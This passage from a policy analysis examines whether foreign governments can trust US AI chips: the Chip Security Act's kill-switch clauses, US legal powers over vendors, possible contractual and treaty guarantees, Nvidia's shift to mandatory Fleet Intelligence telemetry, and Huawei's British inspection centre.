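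Imperfect inspection can still be very useful to a hedging state. In the invented trade dispute described earlier, a promise not to collect data held once the chance of exposure rose above 3.75%. If a vendor altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, and inspectors opened 299 and recognised only half of the altered chips they opened, they would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one. A vendor with customers worldwide would probably not take that risk.

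A rival state gets much less from the same inspection. The function it fears would probably be part of every chip's design, so comparing images of a chip with its design files would not reveal it. The issuing state would also need to use the function only once. Nuclear inspectors hope to notice a violation while there is still time to respond, but a government that discovered a kill switch when its data centres shut down would already have lost the use of its chips.

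## What laws and contracts promise, and what they leave open

A buyer that can't rule out a hidden function by inspection might still hope for a law that forbids anyone to use one. The closest so far is the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require checks on where exported AI chips end up. Its wording falls short of the ban on kill switches that some supporters describe, and it would leave intact the US government's other existing powers over chip vendors.

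### Three versions of one bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025, and eight representatives introduced a House bill of the same name (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version on 26 March 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga then offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 28 June.

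| | May 2025 Senate bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What would satisfy them | Location verification | Audits, attestations, location checks or other approved methods | Audits, attestations, location checks or other approved methods |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
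| If the Secretary of Commerce finds them appropriate | Must require them | May require them | May require them |
| Reporting of suspected diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Left to the Secretary |
| Government record of chips and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

An attestation in this bill is a company's signed assurance that it still has its chips, not a statement from a chip.

Each revision gave the Secretary more discretion. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post in favour of stricter enforcement, Rehman (2026) argues that the deadlines are too long and that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to move chips. A buyer worried about intrusion might welcome the long deadlines and periodic inspections.

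The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The full House had passed its defence bill by October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the Act and two related bills to the defence bill. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, so the wording could still change.

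Companies also disagree about how much the Act could demand, because it covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him privately that of course they could do it.

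### Declining to direct is not forbidding

The May 2025 bill had no clause about kill switches. It would have required a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and chips for export would have had to include any that the Secretary judged appropriate. The kill-switch clause that supporters now cite was already in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a working draft from that July.

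In the June 2026 version, nothing in the Act may be "construed to direct" the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device work only inside a permitted area. The clause also covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The July 2025 draft did not include the word "meaningfully", so the newer wording allows some harm to security.

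Under the June clause, nothing in the Act would oblige the Secretary to require a kill switch, but the Secretary could still choose to require one if the Act or another law gave enough discretion.

Under the Act, the Secretary "may" require "enhanced" mechanisms but does not have to. The studies that come first must examine any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips. A mechanism that prevents use is hard to distinguish from a kill switch, but requiring one would be the Secretary's choice rather than a direction from Congress.

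The Secretary must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, and can require the new mechanisms only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A ministry that already had its chips and kept them would not have to add anything under this provision.

A small change would make the clause much stronger. If it said that nothing in the Act could be construed to *authorise* a kill switch, the Secretary could not use the Act to require one. The change would not affect other laws, and the June amendment expressly preserves the enforcement authority that the Secretary and other agencies have under "any other provision of law". To prevent them from using those laws too, Congress would have to bar officials from requiring a kill switch under any law.

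A court might still read the clause more broadly than its literal wording. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, after the FBI obtained an order for it to write and sign special iPhone software so that investigators could guess a dead gunman's passcode. Apple cited a clause in a 1994 wiretapping law stating that the law "does not authorize" officials to dictate the design of equipment. The government replied that the clause limited only that law. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the court never decided. In February 2016, a New York judge refused to make Apple unlock a drug suspect's phone, partly because Congress had considered giving officials such powers but had not done so.

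A chip vendor could make the same argument in court, but a foreign buyer might not be able to. Export-control decisions are already exempt from the law ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies in court, and the June amendment extends that exemption to the Act. Constitutional challenges might still be possible, but a foreign ministry would struggle to bring one.

### A register of chips and their users

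The June amendment lets the Secretary verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of every such chip with its location and current user. The May 2025 bill required only companies with an export licence or similar authorisation to supply information for this record. The June amendment extends the duty to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, oversight or physical security. This could cover a security contractor at a foreign data centre, although the United States might have no practical way to make it comply.

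Export-control law would protect much of the information in this register from public release, but the amendment does not limit sharing it with American intelligence agencies or set a date for deleting it. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because it could later help verify an international agreement on AI. That is a serious argument for keeping one, though a buyer might prefer that an international body hold it.

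The government does not appear to be planning constant surveillance. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version of the bill would require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. That is too few people to monitor millions of chips by hand, though they could store lists that vendors had compiled.

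The register may also conflict with foreign laws that require certain data to stay in the country. The Secretary's proposed regulations would have to explain how the requirements apply in places with data localisation or privacy laws, "providing flexibility" where those laws call for a different approach. A buyer's government could use this clause to negotiate terms, such as having an inspector read the inventory on site without taking a copy. But the clause does not guarantee that local law will prevail, and the Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

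The rules would also be easier for American cloud companies to meet than for a foreign government that runs its own data centre. A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary could satisfy the Act by attesting that it keeps continuous control of its chips. A foreign ministry could use this option only if the Secretary found it reliable, and even then the wording seems to assume that an American company controls the chips. Otherwise, the ministry would probably face inspections or location checks. A country that builds its own data centre to reduce its dependence on American companies could end up under closer American supervision.

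The Act would not direct the Secretary to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. This gives foreigners less reason to trust the rules. If American companies had to use the same mechanisms, they would have their own reasons to resist dangerous ones, much as everyone's dependence on the internet's root key discourages governments from abusing it.

Buyers with an alternative supplier have some leverage. The Secretary can waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and if export controls have not dealt with enough of the foreign chips outside the rules. A growing market for Huawei's chips could help meet those conditions.

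### Three readings of the bill

CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, maintains that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The passage it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring a kill switch. The June amendment does not mention backdoors or spyware. CAIS Action Fund is right that a timing check can work without a way to stop the chip. It also argues that leaving the data with companies prevents government surveillance, but this is hard to reconcile with the Secretary's power to keep a record of every exported chip and its user.

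The May 2025 version of the bill ordered only a study of ways to modify chips, but the Secretary would have had to require any method found appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes the bill, therefore had reason at the time to fear a kill switch, though it went too far in arguing that manufacturers would "in effect" have to install one. The June amendment omits that part of the study and makes further mechanisms optional.

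The Center also warned that attackers could exploit whatever mechanism a vendor added, and this objection has held up better. Exempting chips in the United States would not protect American data centres if the vendor shipped the same firmware everywhere. The June amendment orders a study of whether enhanced mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities, but allows up to two years to complete it. The first mechanisms must be required within one year, so they could be in use before the study ends.

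In August 2025, *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, claimed that the bill "includes provisions for a remote kill switch". Neither the original bill nor the June amendment contains such a provision. CGTN's broader warning that an American agency might one day be able to disable hardware abroad is harder to dismiss, because the Act would not forbid it. CAIS Action Fund's account is misleading in the opposite direction.

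### What the government can already order

The US government's clearest legal power over a chip vendor is to make it withhold something. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which chips, software and technical help need an export licence. The Congressional Budget Office notes that applications to export advanced AI chips carry no presumption of approval. Commerce can attach conditions to a licence, and because firmware is software, it can restrict updates as well as new chips.

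Since December 2024 the export rules have also covered software keys that unlock controlled hardware or renew permission to use it. The expiring licences in the embedded off-switch and flexHEG designs would probably count as such keys. If so, the government could stop a foreign data centre by forbidding the vendor to renew its licences. The United States already has the institutions to do this for chips that need renewals, whereas Farrell and Newman judged that it lacked the institutions to make internet companies cut off other states.

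The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 offers a stronger basis for making a vendor send a stop command than export law, which mostly permits or prohibits transactions. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president may "direct and compel", as well as prohibit, the use of property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. A chip in a foreign ministry is such property, and an American vendor is within US jurisdiction. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the president may order the vendor to disable the chip.

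Presidents have mainly used this law to freeze assets and forbid dealings. No court has settled whether it could force a company to write and sign new firmware. Apple objected in 2016 partly because it would have had to create software that did not exist. A vendor whose chips already had a kill switch could not make that objection, so buyers have good reason to insist that vendors never build one, even for emergencies.

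The government's powers to demand data are better established. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers of communications and cloud services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" even when it is stored abroad. Investigators need a warrant or other legal process. A company that only sells chips may not count as such a provider, but one that keeps customers' telemetry on its servers might. Investigators could probably get either company's business records with an ordinary subpoena. Minimal disclosure is a strong protection against these demands, because a vendor can't hand over telemetry it never received.

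Surveillance orders are more troubling because they are secret and can require help as well as existing records. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications through American service providers without a separate warrant for each target. A provider must supply the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed for the collection and keep the collection secret. In 2024 Congress widened the law to cover more companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A vendor that remotely manages servers might now be covered. It is unsettled whether an order could force such a vendor to change its firmware, and any ruling on this might be secret.

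Yahoo challenged an order under an earlier version of this law and lost in a secret court in 2008. The government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, which the public learned only in 2014. Yahoo's customers could not have known about the challenge or its outcome at the time. A chip vendor could likewise be secretly ordered to collect data while its promise not to do so stayed on its website.

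### The remote-access rule

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls who uses a chip as well as where it is. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting American chips in other countries without importing them.

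A location check can show that a neocloud's chips are still in Malaysia, but not who is renting them. To enforce the new rule, officials will need information about the neocloud's customers and how much computing power each one uses. That information is more sensitive than a chip's location, especially when the neocloud's customers include its own government. Nvidia is already tightening its terms for foreign customers, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026).

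US export rules also forbid anyone to service an item they know was exported or used in violation of them. A vendor that learned of unlicensed rentals might therefore have to stop providing updates and support.

The rule's timing shows how quickly the terms people rely on can change. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported its release on 16 November, three days before it took effect. It is an interim final rule, which an agency puts into force before considering public comments, and it did not need a vote in Congress. A company that ordered chips in the summer to rent to Chinese customers could have needed a new licence by the time the chips arrived.

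### Guarantees with more force

Buyers could ask for stronger guarantees than the Chip Security Act offers. The value of those guarantees would depend mainly on whether anyone outside the US government could enforce them.

| Guarantee | Who could enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Express ban in US law | American courts, if the law lets buyers sue | Congress repeals it or makes an exception |
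| Penalty in a contract | The court or arbitrators named in the contract | A US order excuses the vendor, at least in American courts |
| Deposit held abroad | The bank or arbitrators in charge of it | The United States puts pressure on the bank |
| Foreign blocking law | The buyer's own courts and regulators | The vendor obeys the United States and accepts the fine |
| Treaty | The other parties, mostly by retaliating | The United States withdraws or breaks it |

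An express ban would have to forbid officials from requiring, requesting or using any function that stops a chip remotely, even if other laws allowed it. It would also have to cover expired licences and new firmware. Congress would probably want an exception for smuggled chips, and a distrustful buyer would then worry about who decided which chips were smuggled.

Bans of this type can restrain a president. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using emergency economic powers to block films, publications and similar material, and in 1994 it widened the ban. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they stopped the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. But in 2024 Congress passed a separate law requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. Congress can also act very quickly in a crisis,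 as it did when it authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An express ban would therefore protect a buyer from a president acting alone, but probably not from the United States in a war.

### Contracts and deposits

A contract could require the vendor to pay if it disabled the chips or collected forbidden data. However, many supply contracts excuse a company that was obeying a government order. The 1977 US emergency powers law also protects anyone who complies with it in good faith from liability "in any court", though only American judges would have to honour that protection.

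The buyer should therefore choose a foreign court or arbitrators, and have the vendor promise to pay whenever an outside party stops the chips, regardless of who gave the order. The payment would work more like insurance than a penalty for breach. More than 170 countries have agreed under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce foreign arbitration awards, so a buyer could pursue the vendor's assets in many places. Courts may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with their country's public policy, and an American court might well do so if the vendor had acted under a presidential order.

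A deposit would spare the buyer from searching for the vendor's assets. The vendor could place money with a bank in a third country, and an arbitrator could release it to the buyer if the chips stopped working. A deposit in dollars would be exposed to US interference, because banks settle many dollar payments through New York. Euros or Swiss francs would be safer, but the United States could still threaten to exclude the bank from its financial system.

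In the invented trade dispute, a deposit of about $4.5 billion would offset the issuing state's remaining gain from disabling the chips. The state stood to gain $2 billion, and it counted a twentieth of its vendor's expected loss, which came to $1.8 billion and left a gap of $0.2 billion. With a 90% chance of detection, it would also count 4.5% of any deposit the vendor stood to lose. In the invented war, the state stood to gain $200 billion and would count only $1.5 billion of its vendor's $30 billion loss. Detection was certain, so it would count 5% of any deposit, and the deposit would have to be nearly $4 trillion to close the $198.5 billion gap.

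### Blocking laws and treaties

Blocking laws forbid companies to obey certain foreign orders. Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with European or national law. If no international agreement covers a request, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific and proportionate and lets a court review the provider's objections. A sweeping secret order would have trouble meeting these conditions.

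Article 32 would apply more clearly to a neocloud than to a company that only makes chips. It covers access to data, so it would not stop a vendor from disabling hardware. Even under a broader law, a vendor facing conflicting orders would have to choose which government to disobey. Wilful breaches of US export controls or emergency orders can lead to up to 20 years in prison, which may deter an American executive more than a European fine would.

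SWIFT faced a similar choice in 2018. The EU had just updated a law forbidding European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran, but SWIFT disconnected several Iranian banks anyway. A blocking law is likely to work better when it binds someone who can physically prevent the forbidden act and has little business in the United States. The local operator of a ministry's gateway could refuse to pass on telemetry or unapproved firmware, whatever the vendor had been ordered to do. That would protect the data and prevent unwanted updates, but the operator could not renew an expiring licence.

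A treaty would bind the United States itself, which the vendor's promises cannot do. It would need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, and Congress might also have to pass a law to carry it out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties create obligations between countries without becoming law that American courts can enforce. A foreign buyer should therefore ask for both a treaty and a law that makes it enforceable in those courts.

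Presidents can also take the United States out of treaties. In December 2001, George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice, without a vote in Congress, that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A chip treaty could require three years' notice, about as long as O'Gara and colleagues expect an AI chip to last. Every chip delivered before the notice would then be near the end of its life when the promise lapsed.

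A government prepared to break the treaty would not wait three years. The other parties could deter it only by threatening something it valued. China could restrict exports of rare earths, and the Netherlands could withhold the machines that TSMC needs to make advanced chips. A small importer with nothing comparable to withhold would depend on larger countries being willing to retaliate on its behalf.

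## How Nvidia's assurances changed from 2025 to 2026

Until a law or treaty binds the issuing state, buyers depend mostly on the vendor's promises. Nvidia set out its position on kill switches and data collection in August 2025. Since then, smuggling cases, new export rules and hostile hearings in Congress have given the company reasons to retreat from it.

### The statement of August 2025

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected backdoors. Nvidia wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", in response both to people who suspected that such controls already existed and to American policymakers who wanted to require them.

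In most of the statement, Nvidia argues that a kill switch would be bad engineering and bad business, because hackers could find and use it and customers would lose trust in American technology. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's denial is somewhat easier to believe because, by this argument, the company has selfish reasons not to build a kill switch.

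Nvidia distinguishes controls built into a chip from optional software. It says it has always supported software tools for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and security fixes "with the user's knowledge and consent". It considers a smartphone's remote-wipe feature similarly harmless because the phone's owner controls it.

Nvidia's denial does not address firmware that it might sign later, which could stop a chip without any special circuit. Nvidia objects to controls that could disable chips without the user's knowledge and consent, so it is unclear whether its objection covers an openly announced licence that customers had to accept to buy the chips. Nvidia also names "independent validation" as part of good security, but it did not invite any government to check its denial.

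### What Fleet Intelligence sends to Nvidia

Fleet Intelligence began as the kind of software Nvidia had called acceptable. The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent runs on the ordinary processor, not the AI chip, and reports to a service that Nvidia operates. Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* says the customer can see all its enrolled servers in close to real time. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it said the data would go to a portal on NGC, its own cloud platform.

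According to the notes that Nvidia (2026) published with the agent's code, the agent collects each chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory and errors, along with the server's processor, disk and network use. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* also lists the versions of the driver, the operating system and other software. Much of this data could interest a foreign intelligence agency.

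| Data the agent collects | What an outsider might learn |
|---|---|
| Power use, temperature and workload of each chip | When a large job starts and stops |
| Activity on the links between chips and between servers | Roughly how many chips share a job |
| Versions of the driver and operating system | Which known security flaws the server still has |
| List of servers and chips | How much computing power the operator has |

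A location check needs almost none of this data. Fleet Intelligence sends it because Nvidia designed the tool for maintenance, which depends on readings such as temperature and error counts. Nvidia could separate maintenance from location checks. The agent can already make its data available on the customer's own machine, so a neocloud could keep the maintenance data there and send only what an export audit requires. Nvidia has not said whether it will allow this.

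Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that Nvidia estimates location from network data and how the customer has set up its systems, not from GPS. Nvidia also uses reply times to its servers. Wccftech, a hardware news site that received a statement from Nvidia, reported that the estimate shows which country a chip is in. An Nvidia official told reporters in December 2025 that the accuracy was about the same as that of other internet-based location services. That is a loose standard, since such services can name the wrong city even when they get the country right.

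Country-level accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China. Telling Malaysia from Singapore is harder, because many Malaysian data centres are in Johor, about 30 km from central Singapore. That distance adds only 0.3 ms to a round trip, which ordinary equipment delays can easily exceed. In such places the location estimate would have to rely on network addresses, which an operator can disguise with a relay.

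Attestation makes it harder to fake a chip's identity, but Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) lists attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For older chips such as the H100 and H200, Nvidia has to trust software on a server that the owner controls. The platform may therefore collect detailed data on honest customers but miss dishonest ones.

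### Open code and read-only access

Nvidia publishes the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. A customer can see what the agent collects, build its own copy and log each message before it leaves. This is much better than a closed program and partly addresses the worry about hidden messages. But the customer can't check what happens to the data on Nvidia's servers, or who else sees it.

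Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it observes the server without changing its settings. Tom's Hardware likewise concluded in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that the tool could not switch off a smuggled chip. Fleet Intelligence is therefore not a kill switch in any ordinary sense, and a customer with good programmers can confirm this for the version it has installed.

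A later version of the agent could behave differently. The commands in *Usage*, a page of Nvidia's documentation for the agent, start it with administrator rights, which let a program change almost anything on a server. Monitoring tools often need such rights to read hardware data, so this is no sign of bad intent, but customers should still read each update before installing it and ask whether Nvidia will let them stay on an old version. Deleting the agent would not close the older route, because the chip would still accept any firmware that Nvidia signed.

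### From optional to required

In December 2025, Nvidia insisted that the service was optional and repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It made the service generally available for free in May 2026. On 30 November, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it.

| Date | What Nvidia announced | Who decides whether to use the tool |
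|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | No kill switches, backdoors or spyware | Tool not yet announced |
| December 2025 | New fleet-monitoring software | The customer |
| May 2026 | General release | The customer |
| 30 November 2026 | Use required for export audits | Nvidia, for neoclouds outside the United States |

Nvidia gave no start date, and it did not say whether the requirement covers chips that neoclouds already own or what happens to a company that refuses. If the requirement applies only to new orders, a neocloud can refuse it and buy elsewhere. If it also applies to installed chips, Nvidia would need a way to punish refusal, most likely by withholding support or future deliveries.

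Fleet Intelligence was already in use on more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, a small share given that Nvidia sells millions of such chips a year. Those customers presumably joined by choice, which suggests that some operators find the tool useful. But their choice is weak evidence of how a ministry would feel about being required to use it.

The requirement does not cover a ministry that runs its own data centre, but it would affect one that rents chips from a local neocloud. Only the neocloud would deal with Nvidia and agree to the monitoring, yet data about the ministry's workloads would go to an American company. A tenant in that position should ask its provider what the agent reports and whether the provider can switch off everything except the location check.

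Some sellers have accepted the change readily. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new American remote-access rule could end up "vilifying an entire region" and slow down business with honest customers. But he said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped those customers get approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it". His consent is qualified, because his company needs the chips and expects to be refused them without that promise.

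The tool's purpose has also changed. In December 2025 Nvidia presented it mainly as a way to find failing parts and use chips more efficiently. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had developed it to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Customers that installed the agent to catch overheating chips are now running software that serves an American enforcement campaign.

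On 30 November, Nvidia also announced a team for global intelligence and national security, whose members have held government posts and will work with the American intelligence community. The team's stated job is to spot diversion, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026) reports that it will coordinate with governments on suspected cases. But a government that fears American spying will notice that the company receiving its neoclouds' telemetry now has a formal channel to American intelligence agencies.

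### What Nvidia told a congressman

Nvidia may have known for some time that it could track its chips. In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that he recalled Nvidia staff privately telling him so while working with him on technical questions. The staff never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account, which Newsroom America summarised.

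In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly doubted that the tracking in the Chip Security Act was feasible. Nvidia had already told Wccftech that it had developed and demonstrated location verification.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the association may have meant catching a smuggler who fakes the signal, which is much harder than showing which country an honest customer's chip is in. Foster supports the bill and is recalling private conversations, but Nvidia's own announcements fit his account better than the association's. A buyer should be wary when a chipmaker or its lobbyists say that a form of control is impossible, since they have an interest in discouraging rules that would require it.

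Foster told the magazine that he plans a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a licence check before the chip could connect. Depending on the design, this could be the kind of control Nvidia rejected in 2025. Nvidia's response to that bill would test its promise better than anything in the past sixteen months.

### Huang's testimony

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the senators that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully." He added that America's national security comes first and that Nvidia would share information with the government to help stop smuggling. He mentioned no exception for orders to disable chips or collect data. For a foreign buyer, his statement is the clearest public evidence of how Nvidia would respond to a lawful order, although any American executive facing that committee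 would probably have said much the same.

Nvidia's assurance about smuggling also changed at the hearing. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of chips being diverted to China. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that she and Senator Jim Banks had asked for an investigation of such remarks in March, after prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. Huang denied lying, but he now told the committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He still had "great confidence" in Nvidia's own customers, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

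A vendor can be wrong about smuggling without being dishonest, because resellers and server makers handle the chips after it sells them. That excuse doesn't apply to a function the vendor designed itself. The episode therefore shows that Nvidia made a confident public statement about something it had not fully checked, but not that its denial of kill switches is false.

### Which promises held

Nobody has shown that an Nvidia chip contains a kill switch, and under pressure Nvidia chose a tool that reports on chips instead of one that stops them. It has also kept its word that users would know about the software, since it announced the requirement publicly and anyone can read the agent's code. Its denial of tracking hardware is still literally true, because Fleet Intelligence is software. But the distinction between hardware and software will matter less to a neocloud that has to run Fleet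 Intelligence than it did when the neocloud could decline.

Nvidia's assurance about consent is the one that narrowed. In 2025 Nvidia defended monitoring software as optional and under the user's control, but for foreign neoclouds it will soon be neither. Nvidia can fairly reply that it never promised to keep such software optional forever. Its August 2025 statement said that backdoors, kill switches and spyware "never will be" how trustworthy systems are built, but it described consent only as something Nvidia had always supported. Buyers should check whether a vendor's assurances cover the future or only the past, and ask for commitments about the future in a contract.

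Nvidia also had good reasons to change course. Its staff inspect customers' sites, but an uncooperative customer can obstruct an inspection. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025 after visits to its data centres. Huang said that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some of its equipment, though he also testified that he had not believed it was diverting chips. Remote checks could help where visits fail. The remote-access rule had also given Nvidia new duties, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes the tool as a way to help apply that rule. If the checks persuade Washington to let more chips be sold abroad, honest neoclouds may benefit overall.

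The way the change happened should worry buyers more than the tool itself. Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act, and Nvidia presented the requirement as its own policy. It made the announcement eleven days after the remote-access rule took effect and three days before Huang appeared before the Senate. The US government apparently did not need to order the company to act. The earlier comparison of gains and losses was based on a reluctant vendor that the state might have to compel, but a vendor that fears losing its export licences may volunteer.

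The new rule, the smuggling investigations and a scandal that led Huang to resign and return within eleven days all happened in the same month, so it is impossible to say which pressure mattered most. Nvidia also risked little by annoying its customers, because few of them could buy comparable chips elsewhere. A vendor with stronger competitors might have held out longer, or given in sooner because it had less influence in Washington.

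The sixteen months without a discovered kill switch are also weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a buyer thought in August 2025 that there was a 20% chance of a hidden switch, and a 5% chance that any such switch would be discovered by now. Out of 100 such cases, 80 would have no switch, 19 would have an undiscovered one, and 1 would have a switch that had been discovered. Since none has been discovered, the buyer should now put the chance at 19 in 99, or about 19%. A switch meant for a war would stay unused in peacetime, and Nvidia's public record would look the same if it had received a secret order to collect data. To reassure a distrustful buyer much more, Nvidia would have to let outsiders examine the chips' firmware and design, which it has not offered to do.

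## Vendors that opened their products to distrustful governments

Other technology companies have gone further than Nvidia to reassure governments that distrust them. Huawei paid for a laboratory where British experts searched its telecoms equipment for flaws. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, let governments read its source code and moved customers' data to Switzerland. Microsoft promised European governments that it would fight any order to cut them off. Huawei and Kaspersky lost much of their business with the governments they were trying to reassure, though seldom because of what inspectors found.

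### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products HCSEC examined. HCSEC's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

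A board chaired by the head of the NCSC, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, has overseen the centre since 2014. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, but it did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work.

At first the inspections helped Huawei. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board lowered its verdict to "only limited assurance", which it repeated in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

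During 2018 the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. Some were basic, such as default login details and programs that a malformed message from the public network could crash. Flaws from earlier versions kept reappearing in newer ones. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board dismissed this as an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

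The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. Its head at the time, Ciaran Martin, said that Britain had seen no evidence of malicious activity by Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *US says Huawei used to enable Chinese spying*. "Limited assurance" therefore reflected careless engineering, which still matters to a government that fears sabotage, because an attacker can use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

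### Was it the same software?

The inspectors also struggled to confirm that the source code they read was the code running in British networks. Doing so required reproducible builds, like those described earlier for chip firmware.

Huawei supplied four products for a trial, but by March 2019 only one had a repeatable build. No British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other software in their networks. The computers Huawei used to build its software contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different files from the same source code. After eight years of inspections, the Oversight Board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) still could not be confident that the centre was inspecting the same code that ran in British networks.

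According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei provided satisfactory matches for eight product builds during 2020 and promised them for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from December 2020. It also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year, but the board found no overall improvement in quality.

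The same report shows how much the centre still depended on Huawei. The letter that authorised its director to manage money and staff lapsed in December 2020, and Huawei replaced it late. Six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre requested that year missed their deadlines. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice. The board was satisfied that the centre had remained independent, but a less cooperative vendor could use the same weak points to slow an inspection.

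### Why Britain removed Huawei

In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the British government decided that Huawei could still supply up to 35% of the 5G access network, which connects phones to masts, but none of the more sensitive core. The NCSC (2020) advised network operators that a 2017 Chinese law could be used to order Huawei to harm Britain. The government knew about this power and about Huawei's poor engineering, and thought it could manage the risk.

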